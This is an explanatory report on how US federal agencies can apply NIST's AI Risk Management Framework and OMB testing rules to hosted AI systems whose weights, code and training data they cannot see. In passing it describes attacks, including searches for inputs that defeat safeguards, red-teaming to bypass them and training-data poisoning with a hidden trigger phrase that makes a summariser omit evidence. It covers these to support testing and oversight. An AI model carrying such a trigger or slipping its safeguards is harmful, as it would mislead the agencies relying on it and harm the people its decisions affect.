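# Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework without the vendor's source code or training data

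## The framework, the federal testing rule and the levels of access

US federal agencies often buy artificial intelligence (AI) instead of building it, and often use it through a service that the seller hosts. The agency can then see what it enters and what the system returns, but not the source code, the training data or the model's weights, which are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Federal policy nevertheless obliges agencies to test many such systems before relying on them. The government's general guidance on managing AI risks is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Knowing how to apply it from outside the model matters more each year as agencies use more AI. They reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than for 2024, according to FedScoop, a trade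 news site.

Buyers see so little partly because of property law. The government usually needs a license to use a company's intellectual property, though it may gain rights in the underlying data where public money paid for the development, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 federal AI purchases by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. But public money paid for little of this technology. Nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 came from industry, and executive orders of 2025 push agencies further toward existing commercial products. Some companies also defend secrecy on its merits. In 2021 Google, lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law, argued that auditing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than reading source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper,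 Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated.

Hosting adds a practical barrier. Officials told GAO that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor supplying capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis, so the agency may never receive a copy of the model. The vendor, meaning the company that holds the contract, may not have a copy either. In a 2024 memo on buying AI, since replaced, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, described a market of data labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and service providers (OMB, 2024). In that market, an integrator may sell access to a model that another company trained, in which case it cannot hand over the weights or training records even if it wants to. Cities and states have even less leverage. Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh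 institute, urged OMB in 2024 to write strong procurement guidelines, partly to correct the "imbalances of power" that smaller governments face when they ask vendors for transparency.

### The NIST framework

NIST released the AI RMF on January 26, 2023, and a complete companion Playbook that March. Congress had directed the work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, so it is meant for buyers as well as developers. It is voluntary and not specific to any sector.

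The consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) summarizes, for banks and insurers, the four functions that make up the framework's core. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies, lines of accountability and risk tolerance. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, before anyone builds or buys the system. Under Measure, it tests and evaluates the system, using numbers where possible and qualitative judgment elsewhere. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first, treats them, and continues to monitor the system in use. Govern applies throughout, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

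NIST is now revising version 1.0. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 was still available for download on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in mid-2026.

### The testing rule

The framework is voluntary for agencies, but OMB requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. Testing is the first minimum practice that agencies must follow under memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB director Russell Vought issued on April 3, 2025 (Vought, 2025).

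In section 4(b)(i), Vought requires agencies to develop pre-deployment testing and prepare plans for mitigating risk. Both must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world. An agency that cannot see the source code, models or data still has to test, using what the memo calls "alternative test methodologies." Vought gives two examples: the agency can send its own queries to the AI service and check what comes back, or it can give the vendor evaluation data (test cases) and get the results.

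So a vendor's refusal does not excuse an agency from testing. The two examples follow the words "such as", so they are not the only options, and an agency could also send the system to an outside laboratory. But Vought did not say how much testing is enough. He set no minimum number of test cases and no required accuracy, and he did not say what an agency should do when no method available to it can test for a risk. Agencies also do not have to ask for the internals first.

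The sentence on alternative methods appears almost word for word in M-24-10, the memo that M-25-21 replaced (OMB, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but the surrounding text has changed. In 2024 OMB wanted test conditions to mirror deployment as closely as possible, and told agencies not to use an AI system unless the results demonstrated its benefits and showed that the agency could sufficiently mitigate its risks. If an agency could not get the data after a reasonable effort, it had to obtain enough descriptive information from the vendor to document where the data came from and how well it suited the task. M-25-21 drops this fallback, though it still requires a summary of the data behind the system as part of a written impact assessment. An agency whose vendor declines to describe its training data therefore has to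 decide for itself what information will suffice.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the differences. For testing without access, this is true of the methods the memos permit, but less true of their standard of proof.

### Which systems the rule covers

Vought defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, employment or government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets such as classified information. Agencies must also presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, determining eligibility for benefits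 and screening job applicants. An official can rebut this presumption by giving written documentation to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The rule does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

Much depends on the meaning of "principal basis." Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but according to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being the principal basis for the agency's action. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, drew on the second point to tell agencies that AI for evaluating applicants, drafting job announcements or reviewing files before an offer is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).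 OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the supporting data, "evaluates the decisional logic" and adopts the result has provided the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets hired, yet would be exempt from the testing duty.

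The objection is stronger where the vendor withholds the internals. An official using a hosted model's ranking can check the applicants' files but cannot inspect how the model ranked them. The tool may print reasons beside each name, but those may not be the reasons that produced the ranking. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on querying a model are often unreliable. If "decisional logic" includes the logic of the tool, the buyers with the least access have the weakest case for taking a use out of the high-impact category.

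### Stopping, waivers, pilots and the 2026 deadline

Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways.

The Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a specific system after a written risk assessment finds that meeting it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would put "an unacceptable impediment" in the way of the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the second ground as more permissive than the Biden administration's standard,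 but that administration's 2024 memo uses the same words. Vendor secrecy alone meets neither ground, and Vought required testing even though he anticipated such secrecy.

The other exemption, which Langevin notes is new, is for pilots. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks it. Where possible, people who deal with the AI must be able to opt in or out, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Pilots appeal to a buyer without access because they yield real inputs and outputs before the agency commits itself. In 2024 OMB encouraged pilots as the final stage of testing. An agency can now run one before doing any of the required testing, and the memo gives no figures for how limited the scale and duration must be.

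Results were uneven when the deadline came. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes replies and public inventories from a survey of 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

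Waivers were rare. In the clearest example, the Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. Reclassifying a use that is hard to test looks easier than getting a waiver, but FedScoop did not report whether lack of access led to any of these changes, or how many of the completed tests relied on queries alone.

### What binds an agency

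Unlike the framework, the memo binds agencies. Its authority comes from two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. When a commenter on the 2024 draft doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using non-compliant AI, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) cited both statutes, along with the office's older authority over federal information technology. In the same document, OMB declined to commit in advance to penalties such as withholding budget approval. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system gains no claim from it. Enforcement depends on OMB's oversight and on what agencies have to publish.

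In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF for risks that the minimum practices did not cover. M-25-21 does not mention the framework, but it encourages agencies to develop practices of their own, and the AI RMF is an obvious source. Agencies must test but have very little instruction on how, and NIST offers a voluntary method. An agency can use the framework to decide what to test and what to do about the results, but using it does not prove compliance with the memo. Other OMB rules add to the records an agency must assemble. ExecutiveGov reports that a later memo, M-26-04, on "unbiased AI" principles, directs agencies to collect key information.

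### Levels of access

How far an agency can apply the framework depends on what its testers can see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", which is listed in the table below as development access. The table also adds a top row for buyers who have only paperwork.

| Access | What the tester gets | One thing it allows |
|---|---|---|
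| Documents only | Descriptions such as a model card, in which a developer sets out a model's tests and limits | Checking whether the developer tested anything like the agency's intended use |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Running the agency's own test cases |
| Grey-box | Part of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible word | Using those probabilities to steer a search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
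| White-box | The model itself, including its weights | Fine-tuning, or further training, to bring out harmful abilities that lie dormant |
| Development | Training data, code and internal test records | Checking whether test cases were in the training data, which would inflate scores |

The rows are not strictly ordered from less access to more. A tester with the training records but no working system can study how the developer built the model but cannot run any test cases, while a tester with the weights may know nothing about the training data. Access to documents is a limited form of development access. Another arrangement, close to white-box access, lets outsiders run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. This matters for procurement because it addresses a developer's fear of theft without limiting the tester to queries. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot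 support a serious audit, though this is disputed.

One of the two methods in M-25-21, querying the service, is black-box access. The other, sending the vendor evaluation data, gives the agency less access, because the vendor runs the test and the agency receives whatever results the vendor returns, with no chance to follow up a strange answer with another question. The vendor also then has the test cases, and in the memo's procurement advice Vought encourages agencies to make sure that developers and vendors do not train their systems on the test data. That is difficult to establish without development access.

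## Which of the framework's tasks can be done from outside the model

NIST had not published its revision of the framework by early December 2026, so agencies still use version 1.0, from 2023, and its Playbook, which NIST will update only after the framework. In July 2024, NIST added a supplement for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). Another profile, for critical infrastructure, was still only a concept note in April 2026. NIST lists the framework under *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that has a new title, although the framework has kept its name.

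The deletions the White House ordered in 2025 could affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. They should matter less to buyers, because the provisions on outside suppliers do not mention any of the subjects to be deleted.

Those labels come from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the framework's tasks. NIST divides each function into numbered categories, such as GOVERN 6, and subcategories, such as GOVERN 6.1. Much of Govern and Map requires no access to a model. An agency can keep an inventory of its AI systems (GOVERN 1.6), assign responsibilities (GOVERN 2.1) and decide how much risk it will accept (MAP 1.5) without asking the vendor for anything. Lack of access starts to matter in the provisions on suppliers and matters most in Measure.

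### The provisions on third-party systems

*Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter on basic concepts in NIST's framework, lists third-party software, hardware and data first among the problems of measuring risk. A developer may measure risk differently from the organization using its system, and may not disclose its method. For example, a developer might report that its model answers 92% of the questions in a public test correctly. A benefits agency needs to know how often the model tells eligible people that they do not qualify, which it cannot calculate from that figure.

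More openness would not fully solve this. NIST points out that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and customers may not realize that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The Playbook's *Measure* chapter adds that current systems do not transfer well outside their training environment, which is a further reason for buyers to do their own testing. NIST concludes that "reliance on local evaluations will be necessary", together with continuous monitoring.

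Three categories deal with suppliers directly. Under GOVERN 6.1, an organization has policies for third-party risks, including intellectual property infringement. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that these policies cover thorough testing, clear instructions for use, and knowledge of the training data, the algorithms, and the system's assumptions and limits. GOVERN 6.2 concerns failures in third-party systems, and NIST suggests that organizations consider backups for vital ones and check that their incident plans cover them.

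An agency can meet GOVERN 6.1, as worded, by having policies. For example, an agency whose policy is to learn about training data still has that policy if the vendor doesn't answer its questions. Meeting GOVERN 6.1 is therefore evidence only about the agency's management, not about the system.

MAP 4 concerns the components of an AI system. A hosted chatbot, for example, might combine one company's model with another's search index and a reseller's content filter. Under MAP 4.1 the agency maps the technical and legal risks of each component, and under MAP 4.2 it identifies the internal controls on those risks. From outside, it can list only the components that the vendor names or that are evident from using the service. It can test whether an advertised filter blocks anything, but it has to take on trust any control that can't be detected in the output, such as a limit on which employees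 can change the model.

Under MANAGE 3.1, the agency regularly monitors third-party resources and applies and documents controls. MANAGE 3.2 extends this monitoring to pre-trained models, which one organization has trained and another builds on. An agency can track a service's outputs over time but may not be able to tell whether a change came from a new model, a new filter or different questions from its own staff. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, draws two main lessons from the Manage function: organizations should take responsibility for third-party systems and stop using tools that prove untrustworthy.

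The Generative AI Profile adds more specific actions. NIST limited its working group on the profile to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Under GOVERN 6, according to an unofficial copy of the profile's actions (myctrl.tools, *Govern 6*), organizations should maintain well-defined contracts and service-level agreements, which set the standard of service a vendor owes. This may be the most useful supplier provision for a buyer, because a contract can oblige a vendor to hand over what a policy can only request.

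### Sorting the Measure tasks

MEASURE 2 contains the evaluations themselves, in 13 subcategories. NIST does not sort them by the access they require, but the suggested actions in its Playbook are specific enough for a reader to do so. For some, an agency needs only the system's outputs on inputs it chooses. Others depend on facts the vendor or developer could state, such as how long the service stores users' questions. The agency can ask for these facts but usually cannot check them. Still others require analysis of the weights, code or training data. A developer could do that analysis and report the result, but the agency would be relying on the developer's statement because it could not make the measurement itself.

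| Characteristic | What the agency can measure alone | What it knows only from the vendor's statement | What needs internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability (2.5) | Error rates on its own cases; variation between answers | The conditions for which the developer built the system | Retraining to check stability; overlap between test cases and training data |
| Safety (2.6) | Behavior under stress and outside the intended use; downtime | Failed designs and near misses during development | Harmful abilities that lie dormant |
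| Security and resilience (2.7) | How long testers take to get past the safeguards | Security audits and staff screening | Planted training data |
| Explainability (2.9) | Whether staff understand the explanations; whether similar cases get similar ones | Type of model, input features and decision thresholds | Whether an explanation matches the model's computation |
| Privacy (2.10) | Personal information that appears in outputs | What the service stores, and who can see it | How easily someone could identify people in the training data |
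| Fairness and bias (2.11) | Differences in error rates between groups | Whom the training data represents | The cause of a difference |

Validity is the quality an outsider can test best. NIST wants organizations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment (MEASURE 2.3), and the agency deploying the system knows those conditions better than the developer does. It has real case files, the staff who will use the system and, often, past decisions to compare with the outputs. The measures NIST suggests include false positive and false negative rates and confidence intervals, which express the uncertainty in an estimate. The agency can calculate all of them from inputs and outputs alone if it has enough cases with known answers. But under MEASURE 2.5 it also documents how far results may generalize beyond the conditions of development, and only the developer can describe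 those conditions. The agency also cannot use cross-validation, another method on NIST's list, because it requires the data and the ability to retrain. The method involves training a model repeatedly on part of a dataset and testing each version on the remainder.

NIST's standard for safety calls for an organization to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance, and that the system can "fail safely" when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. An agency can ask a system questions outside its purpose, send it heavy traffic and recreate the conditions of known incidents. It can also record downtime and how quickly people respond to failures. But this demonstrates safety only under the conditions the agency tried. NIST also counts avoiding past failed designs as safety work, and the agency will learn about a developer's failed designs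 only if the developer describes them. To bring out dormant harmful abilities, the agency needs access to the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

For security, NIST recommends red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and suggests recording measures such as how long they take to bypass a safeguard. It also recommends red-teaming to find mismatches between claimed and actual performance, which helps a buyer who has little besides the vendor's claims. Audits and staff screening happen on the vendor's premises, so the agency depends on what the vendor reports. NIST adds that a third party's failure to provide relevant security information may be a sign of risk. The agency can therefore record a refusal as evidence of risk, but the evidence is weak because a reseller may not have the information.

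Data poisoning, which NIST lists among the common security concerns, belongs in the last column. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when an input contains a particular phrase. Testers who do not know the phrase are unlikely to try it. Someone with the training data could search for planted examples, although the search could be slow and inconclusive if the dataset is large.

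An agency can only partly test explainability from outside the model. NIST suggests testing explanations for fidelity, meaning whether they match what the model did, as well as for consistency and robustness. An agency can test consistency by submitting nearly identical cases. For fidelity, it can find evidence that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but it cannot confirm that the explanation is faithful. Suppose a hiring tool gives lack of experience as its reason for ranking an applicant low. The agency can add ten years of experience to the application and resubmit it. If the ranking does not move, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. If the ranking rises, experience matters, but the applicant's address might matter too, even though the explanation left it out. NIST also recommends inherently explainable models where possible, such as decision trees and rule-based systems.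 An agency can favor these when it chooses what to buy, though this helps only if the vendor will show it the rules.

To protect privacy, the agency can check outputs for personal information and control what its own staff enter, but it has to rely on the vendor's account of how data is stored and who can access it. NIST also suggests measuring how easily someone could identify individuals in a dataset, such as by *k*-anonymity. A dataset is *k*-anonymous if each person's identifying details match those of at least *k* − 1 other people in it. If *k* is 5 and the identifying details are age, sex and ZIP code, an attacker who knows all three about someone can narrow the search to no fewer than five records. The agency can't calculate *k* by querying the model, because that requires counting matches in the dataset, though queries can reveal that the model leaks a particular person's details.

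The agency can do much of its fairness testing from outside the model. The measures NIST names include demographic parity, under which each group receives favorable outcomes at the same rate, and equalized odds, under which each group has the same true positive and false positive rates. The agency can calculate demographic parity from the outputs if it knows which group each test case belongs to. For equalized odds, it also needs the correct outcomes. It may find a gap without being able to explain it, since the cause could be unbalanced training data or an input, such as ZIP code, that stands in for race. NIST lists corrections to the data, the training process and the outputs, but without access to the model's internals, the agency can correct only the outputs itself.

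The agency itself holds much of the evidence for MEASURE 2.8, on transparency and accountability, such as how often staff override the system and how many people complain. Only the developer can report the energy used to train a model (MEASURE 2.12). Most buyers also cannot carry out one action in the Generative AI Profile, which, according to myctrl.tools, asks organizations to evaluate the quality and integrity of training data.

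How much a buyer loses without access to the model's internals depends on the use. When a model's output causes someone to be wrongly refused a benefit, an agency can count that error without seeing inside the model. It is harder for the agency to rule out rare or hidden behavior, or to predict what will happen when its cases change. Testing from outside therefore works better for a tool that sorts one kind of form, with little variation from year to year, than for an assistant that thousands of employees use for any task they choose.

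### Recording risks that nobody measured

NIST does not expect organizations to measure everything. Under MEASURE 1.1, they start with the most significant risks and document any they "will not – or cannot" measure. The Playbook suggests also giving a justification, and the Generative AI Profile contains a similar action.

"Will not" means that the agency has chosen not to measure a risk, perhaps to save money or time, and could reverse that choice. "Cannot" means that it has no usable method at its level of access. An agency that never asked for the training records should not write "cannot" beside a risk that those records would have helped it assess.

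The agency should not write "low" either. NIST states that being unable to measure risks does not imply that a system poses a high or low risk. The agency can fill in the form better by using NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. An agency can often judge the severity without knowing the probability. It knows what happens to a claimant after a wrongful denial, even if it does not know how often the system will cause one.

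Imagine an agency that uses a hosted model to summarize medical files for the examiners who decide benefit claims. An honest entry for the risk of planted training data might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone may have planted text in the training data so that a certain phrase in a file makes the summary omit evidence. |
| Why there is no measurement | Cannot measure. The search would need the training data or the weights. |
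| Requests made | The vendor resells the model and has neither. The developer declined on March 20. |
| Related tests | Summaries of 400 past files had no unexplained omissions. This is weak evidence about phrases that were not in those files. |
| Severity | High. A claimant could go without benefits for months during an appeal. |
| Likelihood | Unknown. |
| Tracking | Examiners read one file in 20 in full. The appeals office reports every case that turned on omitted evidence. |
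| Decision | The deputy administrator accepts the risk until September 30, or until the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first. |

A worse entry would be "Low: vendor reports no incidents," because it bases a rating on missing evidence and hides the fact that nobody looked. The longer version also lets a later reader reopen the question if the developer publishes an account of its training data or the agency changes vendors.

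The tracking field corresponds to MEASURE 3.2, which covers risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. NIST's suggestions include giving people ways to challenge faulty outputs, doing research with users, offering bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, and making particular people responsible for the tracking. Appeals are useful but undercount the harm, because a claimant who never learns what the summary omitted has no reason to mention it.

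The agency also has to include unmeasured risks in its wider record of risk. Under MANAGE 1.4, organizations document residual risk, which NIST defines there as the sum of all unmitigated risks. That sum can't be calculated when some of the risks are unmeasured. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, offers a more practical approach that doesn't require numbers, which is to mark each residual risk as accepted, transferred or subject to minimal mitigation.

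Others in the organization may press for a number. In October 2026 NIST released a draft guide to managing technology risks, including those of what it now calls "super intelligence", alongside an organization's other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced the draft, describes expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. That makes sense for most risks, but an official who must put a dollar figure on the risk of planted training data will have to guess. It would be better to report "unknown" to the executives, along with the severity.

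### The objection that there are no pass marks

The AI RMF allows an agency to do very little. NIST says Playbook users may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them, and the actions in the framework's core "do not constitute a checklist". The framework also sets no minimum score. A buyer could send a system 20 questions, list every other risk as unmeasured and announce that it follows the AI RMF, and it would be hard to find a sentence in the framework that proved the buyer wrong.

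This could happen even with more testing. The safety standard, MEASURE 2.6, requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organization's tolerance, but the organization sets that tolerance and can always pass by setting it after seeing the results.

Under NIST's framework, the user has to set the risk tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use. A 3% error rate might be tolerable in a tool that routes mail between offices, where a clerk can forward a stray letter, but intolerable in one that flags people for benefit fraud. NIST says organizations should follow the limits that laws, regulations and professional standards already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. If a system presents unacceptable risks, they should safely stop deploying it until they can manage those risks.

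But the reply explains only why NIST does not set the number, not who will hold buyers to the number they set. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF alone will not bring about the accountability or incentives that effective risk management needs. Federal agencies have to get those from OMB, whose memo sets no required accuracy either.

An agency can make its claim more credible by setting its risk tolerance before it sends the first query. The framework's structure encourages this but does not require it. Tolerance belongs to Map (MAP 1.5), where NIST expects most users to begin before they measure, but users may perform the functions in any order. A dated record of the tolerance, signed by a senior official, would show whether the agency changed it afterwards. Under MEASURE 1.3, the agency can also involve independent assessors, who have less reason to want the system to pass.

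Some agencies will not be able to settle on a risk tolerance. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" in such cases. Even with better access to the model, officials would still have to decide how many wrongful denials they would accept from the system.

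## Documents supplied by the vendor

Most of what an agency knows about a purchased model before testing it comes from documents the developer wrote. These documents are easy to get and can cover things that querying the model cannot reveal, such as how it was trained. Their weakness is that the company writing them usually profits from the model's sale. Since December 2025, agencies have had to request some of these documents whenever they buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots.

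### What agencies must request

The duty comes from OMB memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which Vought signed on December 11, 2025. It applies to every LLM an agency procures, whether or not the use is high-impact, except in national security systems. For models under a free open-source license, agencies only need procedures for checking them before use.

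The memo implements an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and its two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas" and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

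OMB did not write M-26-04 to manage risk in general. An agency could establish that a model is politically even-handed without knowing how often it misreads a pay stub. In a footnote, however, OMB allows agencies to use the vendor's documents more broadly when comparing offers, if the solicitation (the notice inviting bids) includes the relevant evaluation factors. An agency that wants to judge accuracy or security from a model card should therefore say so in the solicitation.

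Every solicitation for an LLM must request four items:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- model, system "and/or" data cards, which often summarize the training process, the risks and mitigations, and the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models);
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
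- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. Because the minimum requirement joins the three with "and/or", a vendor can meet it without supplying any document specifically about its data.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB mentions public-facing models as a likely case.

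| Subject | What the agency may request |
|---|---|
| Training and configuration | Steps that affect factual accuracy; the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions given to the model; the kinds of output that filters block; red-teaming for bias; any training done abroad; changes made to comply with foreign regulations |
| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
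| Controls for the customer | Adjustable instructions and filters; tools for comparing outputs or models; features that cite sources |
| Changes by a vendor that is not the developer | Filters, instructions or further training added to the developer's model |

Changes by the vendor are worth asking about in almost every purchase through an integrator, because the developer's test results may no longer hold once another company has added its own filter. However, OMB wants these extra requests to focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, so an agency seeking security test results would do better to cite its duties under M-25-21.

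OMB also advises agencies, where practicable, not to compel vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights," which gives a contracting officer a reason not to ask. However, M-25-21 requires agencies to share custom-developed code and weights across the government, including those they bought, unless an exception such as a contract term prevents it.

OMB expects less information from resellers. It says that more is generally available closer to the original developer, and that what an agency can get through a reseller, integrator or platform will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Agencies should "consider these nuances" when applying the requirements, but they must still ask about the development and operation of an LLM that is included in another software product. OMB does not explain what to do if the developer refuses to cooperate.

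Agencies must put requirements on the two principles into new solicitations. They should also add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", at the latest before using an option to extend. OMB tells agencies to mark these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which helps them terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An agency signing a contract that runs past that date should therefore write the vendor's duty to supply documents into the contract itself, for example through the General Services Administration's clause.

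### The data summary an agency may be unable to write

M-25-21 requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before deploying any high-impact AI. The assessment must summarize the data used in the system's "design, development, training, testing, and operation" and the data's fitness for the intended purpose. It must also describe how the data was collected and prepared and, where applicable, what the data contains about classes protected by nondiscrimination law.

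Vought gave agencies that cannot see the data an alternative for testing but not for the summary, so an agency may have to describe a collection process it has never seen. M-26-04 only partly solves this problem, because a data card is optional and neither of its lists explicitly includes the sources of the training data.

The agency that uses a hosted model to summarize medical files can fully describe the data used in operation, which is its claim files, and the data in its tests. For the original training, it may have only a passage in a system card. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) points to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, which mentions public internet data, data obtained through partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The agency could copy this description into its assessment, but it would fit many chatbots and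 would not help anyone judge whether the model has learned from medical records like the agency's.

To get a better summary of the training data, an agency could borrow the questions on data from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 items of disclosure. These questions cover how the developer acquired its data, the data's size, languages and subject areas, and the five largest sources of each kind, including public datasets, licensed material, users' data and synthetic data (data that a model generated). Asking for five sources instead of a full list makes refusal harder to justify. The index also gives a developer credit for stating that it lacks a piece of information if it names the company that has it, a rule that would suit resellers.

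An AI bill of materials is another possible source. It is machine-readable and extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components and licenses, to models and datasets. A good one would name the base model, datasets, license and known limitations, and would help an agency list a product's components for NIST's MAP 4.

An agency is unlikely to get a good AI bill of materials by generating it from public information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The generator scored each bill for completeness out of 100. The mean was 54.31, and none scored above 68.7.

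Even these scores overstate how complete the bills are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every bill contained. The category for model-card information, including limitations and ethical considerations, was on average 19.51% complete. About 39% of the bills listed datasets. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. A vendor could prepare a much more complete bill for a paying customer, since it can draw on records that aren't public.

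Erfan and colleagues also describe tools that create a signed bill while the developer is training the model. The tools can record hashes, short codes computed from files, which change if the files change. An auditor with access to the data could later check that it matches what the developer recorded. This is better evidence than a description written afterwards, though it does not establish that the data suits the agency's task.

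If the developer still discloses little, the agency should write "unknown" in that part of the summary and list its requests. Under M-25-21, an independent reviewer within the agency must identify gaps in the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it, so someone with the authority to object will see that the information is missing. The agency can also test the model on its own files to help judge whether it is fit for the job. Good results are more direct evidence of fitness than a list of datasets would be, but they do not show what the training data contained about protected groups.

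### How complete the documents are

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the mean was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed much more about how customers may use their models than about how they made and tested them.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, of 13 |
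|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 3 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test cases | 0 |

OMB requires federal buyers to request the acceptable use policy, which companies already publish. M-25-21 requires agencies to summarize the properties of training data, but companies earned an average of only 15% of the available points on this topic, and eight earned none.

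The last row is zero because none of the 13 companies disclosed enough in its documents for an outsider to rule out overlap between training and test data. Such overlap inflates scores, so an agency should treat every score in a model card as one that could be inflated.

The mean had been 58 in 2024, but the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. The researchers had changed all but nine of the 100 questions, making some stricter. Only seven companies sent reports, against 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search public sources for the other six. Some companies did stop disclosing things. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also covers models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so its scores are a better guide to a company's habits than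 to the documents for its current product.

Asking companies for more information does help. After the researchers sent each company its draft scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 disclosures, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. An agency with a contract to award has more leverage than a team of academics, so it should not assume that a thin model card contains everything the developer will disclose. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report, though, and Microsoft was among those that declined.

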